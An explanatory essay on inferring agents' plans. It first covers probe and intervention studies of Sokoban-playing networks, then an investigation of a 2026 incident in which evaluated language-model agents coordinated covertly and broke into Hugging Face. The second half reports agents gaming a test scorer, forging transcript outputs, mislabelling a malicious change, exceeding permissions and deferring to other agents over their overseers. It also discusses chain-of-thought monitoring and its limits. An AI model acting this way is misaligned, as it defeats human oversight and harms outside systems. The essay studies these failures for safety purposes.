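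These are hand-made levels and selected examples, and "the agent noticed that the corridor was blocked" is an interpretation of arrows that changed. There is also some quantitative evidence. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its arrows became better predictions of its eventual actions. In another set of levels, the agent had to avoid sealing off a corridor with a box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, it needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three steps of standing still when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the path has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

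### Writing in a different plan

To change the label of a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for the new label to the network's numbers for that square:

new g = g + w_k.

In the example with two numbers, adding the weights for "up" changes (0.2, 0.6) to (1.2, 0.6), which switches the probe's answer from "right" to "up". The important question is whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

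They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Both counts include rotations and reflections. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route. They also wrote a direction on the first square of the long route until the agent had made that move. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

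As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of about the same size. The table shows how often the agent took the long way.

| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

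The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, so merely disturbing the network is sometimes enough to keep the agent from taking the short path. Their results also varied widely between sets. The comparison is most convincing for the box's route in the third layer and weakest for the box's route in the first.

The researchers inserted only one arrow of the long path, and the network filled in the rest. In their examples, the probe showed a connected long path after four steps. However, most of what they inserted was the label "never", and an agent that can't take the short path may find the long one without the arrow. When they left out the "never" labels, success fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. The box experiments are therefore better evidence that the agent follows an inserted arrow.

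Bush and colleagues also used arrows to help the agent. In 200 levels with a box and target at the mouth of a corridor, the agent always pushed the box onto the target, sealed the corridor and failed. It could solve most of these levels if it first stood still for long enough. Inserting a single arrow that sent the agent into the corridor, or moved the box out of the way, also let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This is hard to explain as damage, which would rarely make an agent better at a puzzle. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, changing the agent's arrow worked well, but changing the box's arrow did no better than random weights.

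All of these levels were made for the purpose, whereas Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar DRC on standard hard levels. They changed the label on one square at a time and checked whether the agent acted accordingly. Changing the direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time. On a more lenient count, where success with any of the three other directions was enough, it worked 82.5% of the time. This count allows for pushes that would ruin the level. Changing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the lenient count, even though the probe for it had an F1 of 0.72. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

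### Why a probe isn't enough

The agent-direction probe shows that information can be readable from a network but have little influence on its behaviour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the general point that probes mainly support the claim that information is present in a network, while interventions support the claim that the network's behaviour depends on it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a negative case from language models, in which probes were used to find features for the animal that a model would name in its next sentence. Changing those features didn't have the causal effect that the paper requires of a plan, and the paper concludes that planning was unlikely there. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a network can also contain information about the future because that information helps with the present prediction.

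Bush and colleagues found a milder mismatch in a ResNet, a network without memory that they also trained on Sokoban. Their probes were more accurate in its later layers, but interventions worked very well in the first. Someone who looked only at probe accuracy would have picked the wrong place to change the plan.

It is hard to infer an agent's intentions from a log, because the agent may have had no other way to go. This kind of intervention also avoids that problem. In the Sokoban levels, both routes were open and the board stayed the same. Only the numbers inside the network changed, so they must have caused the change in route.

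### How the network extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, some of the same researchers studied how the DRC from the 2024 experiments builds its plan, without relying on probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Each layer has 32 "channels", each containing one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that represent future movement, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

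Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network constructs a path in stages:

1. It raises the numbers next to boxes, targets and the agent in the channels for plausible directions.
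2. At each tick, learned weights extend these pieces of path, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Continuing straight on gets more weight than turning.
3. A wall produces a negative number. The same weights pass it back along the path, which erases the last few squares and lets another route grow.
4. If two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

In one level, where a path ran into a wall, the researchers forced the negative numbers there to be positive. The network then no longer backtracked and planned a path straight through the wall. They also increased the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels (including the outer walls).

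Changing the path channels directly gave better control than the probes had, raising the success rate for the agent's direction from 20.7% to 53.2%. Both figures are low partly because the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers hadn't excluded the moves where it was. For boxes, the rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, and the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, but this is too strong for boxes, where the probe had worked nearly as well.

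The network extends all its paths at about the same speed, so the shorter of two routes usually connects box and target first and then suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route. Because every step reduces the agent's reward, an observer might think that it chooses the shorter route by comparing how much reward it would lose on each. That explanation would be false, because the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. Saying that the agent prefers short routes still predicts its behaviour well in ordinary levels.

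Researchers differ on whether to call this process a search. Bush and colleagues say it resembles a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network wasn't searching in that sense. The 2025 paper treats the path channels as something like a value function and describes the network as a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. We can accept the mechanism without settling this question, because the experiments on walls and competing paths don't depend on whether we call it a search.

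### An action for each place

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but did only somewhat better than probes given the board. The researchers regard the hypothesis as falsified, though it is more exact to say that the network doesn't seem to store such a list in a form that a linear probe can read.

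The network doesn't seem to store only a set of places either. Probes that predicted just whether the agent would visit a square again scored only slightly higher than probes that also predicted the direction. If the network had stored places alone, leaving out the direction should have made the task much easier.

The plan therefore ties each action to a place. For the delivery robot, it would be an arrow in each of the five cells on the way to the door. If someone moved the robot one cell further along the route, following the list "right, right, up, right, up" would take it past the door, but following the arrows would still bring it there. The plan resembles a small part of a policy, with an action for each cell on the route and none for the others.

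Arrows on a board don't show the order of the moves. A person may be unable to tell which of two paths the agent will follow first, and one arrow can't represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The path channels partly solve the second problem. Short-term channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. A later move passes to the short-term channel once the earlier one is over.

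A chain of arrows from a box to a target also suggests the intermediate goal of getting that box onto that target. This is a fair summary of the chain, but the network may not store the goal separately. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. The probe had an F1 of 0.54, and changing its answer changed the agent's action to match in only 13.2% of cases, even on the lenient count. Targets still matter because paths grow backward from them, so the goal may influence the agent through the path rather than through a separate representation.

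Bush and colleagues saw stronger signs of intermediate goals in a DRC that played a small Pac-Man game. The probe for the agent's next approach, which had worked in Sokoban, found little. A version limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the paths it showed often led to a pill or an edible ghost. The researchers suspect that the agent plans in terms of such objects and that the concepts they probed for only correlate with the ones it actually uses. Their results for this game are preliminary and include no interventions.

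*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that probes could identify subgoals directly from the activity of a network trained on recorded behaviour in a grid world. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network. But these were the subgoals behind the recorded behaviour, which the network had learned to predict as an observer would.

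### Small networks and chosen concepts

The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its memory also has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about a square. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in two DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks and in the ResNet, but these networks also keep the board's layout. In a network without that layout, researchers would have to probe all of a layer's activity at once.

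Researchers can probe only for concepts they have thought of, just as they can test a policy graph only for desires they have registered. This problem is smaller when they read channels directly, but they still have to label the channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96. They did find the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

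*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the findings into separate claims that researchers can check. These include the claims that the network represents consequences several steps ahead, revises a plan when the route is infeasible, and extends several partial plans in parallel. Separating them helps because a new network might have some of these properties and not others.

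Neither group tested whether the arrows help people understand the agent. Asking people to predict the next action would be too easy, since an arrow on the agent's path gives the answer. In a better test, researchers would show people the arrows, add a wall, and ask which box the agent will now take to which target. Other participants would see the board without arrows, or be told only the target for each box. Comparing those told only the targets with those shown the arrows would show whether people need the route or only the goal.

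## Language-model agents: action logs, stated plans and the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

An agent built on a language model often writes its plan in English before acting on it, whereas Bush and colleagues needed probes to find the plan inside their Sokoban network.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its task and the results of its earlier actions, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, such as running a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the output, and a transcript stores all of this. The actions and outputs form a log, which supports an action-based explanation. The reasoning, usually called the chain of thought, provides a state-based explanation whenever it names something the agent is trying to bring about.

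Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent opens the test file. It may be looking for the input that causes the failure, or it may be about to rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. The action log up to that point is the same in both cases. If the agent's written reasoning includes a plan to rewrite the test, a supervisor can stop the agent in time, provided the reasoning reliably predicts what the agent does next.

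In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left a very large record of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August.

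### An evaluation with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

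OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 agents used a shared software service as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

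Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. The agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include.

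This behaviour would baffle someone who knew how the scoring really worked, because an agent that wants to pass and has the right answer should submit it. As with the wasp in the trap, the behaviour makes sense once we include the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring in the explanation. They stated this belief repeatedly in their reasoning and on the board.

### What the logs establish

METR worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely sender for another six. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

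The scale of the incident and the order of events are therefore fairly certain, whether or not the agents described their aims truthfully. The figure of 700 attackers is less exact, because it relies on an AI classifier to detect which transcripts showed an agent taking part.

The records also provide some evidence about motives that doesn't come from the agents' reasoning. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, but it doesn't show what they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

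A log is easy to check only if the agent can't alter it. These agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which they had succeeded at least once. In one trial, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though better forgeries would have been harder to detect. In its technical report, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are compatible if those graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. However, METR guesses that a scorer looking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR had.

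### How METR inferred the purpose

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Part of the evidence comes from the message board. One agent with a large budget had sent hundreds of assignments to others, most of them about making a cheat look legitimate. By 10 July, most messages concerned ways to replace the target program, tamper with records or interfere with the grading. The attack grew out of this work, because agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer operated.

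METR also examined 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled the reasons they gave, and it could label several reasons for one agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
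| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels hardly separate the two main explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have been labelled with both of the top two reasons. METR therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to label each agent with one primary motive. That label was the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

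METR isn't very confident in this conclusion, because the investigators had no time to inspect the classifications carefully and think the two motives were often hard to distinguish. An agent might take the same action to get the record of another agent's attempt whether it wanted the solution in that record or wanted to see how the scorer had treated the attempt.

Many agents had no definite plan. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that Hugging Face might hold hidden logs for its exact task, and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. It added that it had plenty of budget and could "help broader ecosystem". METR found that agents often joined with the broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Explaining these agents' behaviour by a single goal would make it look more purposeful than it was.

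### Agents that already had the flag

OpenAI describes the motive differently, calling agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Fortune (2026) had similarly said in July, before either report appeared, that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But OpenAI also says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they kept working on the attack because of their reasoning about the imagined scorer.

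This is better evidence for METR's view than the split between 60% and 30%. Many agents had obtained the flag days before the attack and carried on anyway, which is close to Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome. Getting the flag was therefore not a sufficient reason for what they did.

However, "the answer" could also mean a worked solution that uses the intended weakness. An agent with the flag still lacked such a solution, which would have satisfied the scorer it imagined. METR replies that many agents were already very confident that no solution existed. That makes it less likely that they were looking for one, though a very confident agent may still look.

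The two reports therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. Both describe agents trying to pass a test without doing what it asked. Learning about the scorer and finding a worked solution are both intermediate goals toward this, and an agent could pursue both by collecting the same files.

The agent that had handed out so many assignments also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break into, and it sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if it had been after the connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

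An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and tell some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted the flag and stopped, while the others went on to attack, the imagined check would be the cause. METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. In a related test after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The behaviour evidently depends on the setting, but either motive could have weakened, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

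Some agents also acted for others in ways that the goal of passing their own task explains poorly. Several ran risky experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the rest of the group information. Others urged one agent, which had a very large budget left, to end its run early for such an experiment. It believed that it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag too soon. Weighing its own prospects against the group's benefit, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An observer who had registered only "pass the task" as a possible goal, as one might with a policy graph, would have had trouble explaining this decision.

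### Why the purpose matters

The purpose made little difference to the damage to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits both explanations, and under either one the agents entered systems they had no permission to use.

The purpose matters more for predicting what such agents will do next. If their goal is to get the answers, they should stop once they have them, and developers can reduce the risk by keeping answers out of reach. If their goal is to fool a scorer, having the answers doesn't stop them, and they may interfere with any check they treat as an obstacle to passing, including the logs that people use to supervise them. The forged outputs are an example of such interference, since an agent whose only goal was to get the answers would have had no use for them.

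In the cases METR saw, when agents reasoned about altering transcripts, their aim was always to trick the automated scorer. A search for reasoning about evading human detection found only rare and weak examples. Trying to trick a scorer is less worrying than planning to mislead OpenAI's staff, but a forged log can mislead a person even if the agent didn't intend it to.

In a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended. This also rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agents thought the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did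 so.

### When to trust a stated plan

Most of these conclusions about purpose depend on the chain of thought, so it matters whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the behaviour. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can look for signs of a mismatch:

- They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model changes its answer to fit the hint but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause.
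- They ask questions that can't have the same answer, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both and gives a different argument each time is probably justifying an answer it had reached in some other way.
- They change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

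The last method resembles Bush and colleagues' experiments, except that the researchers edit words instead of a network's internal numbers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work that applied it to Anthropic's Claude models, and reports that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without planting hints. It found that "thinking" models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer, were generally more faithful than others but "still not entirely faithful". *Lie to Me* mentions another comparison that found reasoning models substantially more faithful, but it used only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

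*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a supervisor can detect what matters from the reasoning. Reasoning may look faithful but still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor. For example, an agent might truthfully explain that it is downloading a file to study the scorer, but not mention that it has no permission to download it.

These tests mostly concern single questions, which a model may be able to answer without using its written reasoning. An agent that works for days probably depends more on what it writes. When the agent that founded the message board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer read that the first agent had already inspected a piece of software, and decided it didn't need to. The notes therefore influenced what the newcomer did, whether or not every reason in them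 was accurate.

The agents in this incident seem to have been unusually candid in their chains of thought. They wrote about forging records, and METR looked for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents appear to have assumed that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If so, the candour depends on how developers train the models and on what the agents expect their readers to see, and both could change.

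Text that agents wrote for outsiders was much less reliable. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary diagnostics, which would have misled anyone who took the description as the agent's purpose. It therefore matters who a statement was for and whether that reader could have stopped the agent.

Even a sincere plan can be a poor prediction of what an agent will do. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. In another case, an agent considered e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the idea, and the first seems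 to have complied. The two agents that hesitated expressed similar doubts, so a supervisor who read only those doubts couldn't have told which one would go ahead, because that depended on the other agents' replies.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning as it appears can still provide a warning. OpenAI had automated systems for monitoring chains of thought, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the system would detect unfamiliar behaviour, because the test was retrospective and OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models with tool access that are at least as capable as GPT-5.6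 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship, the requirement covers all use with tools.

### Summaries of a record too long to read

Nobody could have read the whole record of this incident, because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to understand and could check only in part. Some mistakes went unnoticed for some time.

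METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it first described the malicious change that an agent had labelled as diagnostics, it didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, the model suggested that its first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

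A summary of an agent's goals can therefore repeat the agent's justification to the person who is supposed to judge it. In this case, seeing the change next to its label would have revealed the deception, much as the meal's name revealed the kitchen assistant's bad advice.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst adds a further risk, because the model had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately gave a misleading picture, although METR noticed no specific case of lying.

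Researchers could test how best to present such records by showing people the same transcripts as a list of steps, a summary of the agent's goals, or both. Participants would judge whether the agent had left its assigned task and predict what it did next. Some transcripts should contain a false stated purpose, as the one with the diagnostics label did, because goal summaries could make people worse at noticing when an agent misstates its purpose, even if they help when the stated purpose is true.
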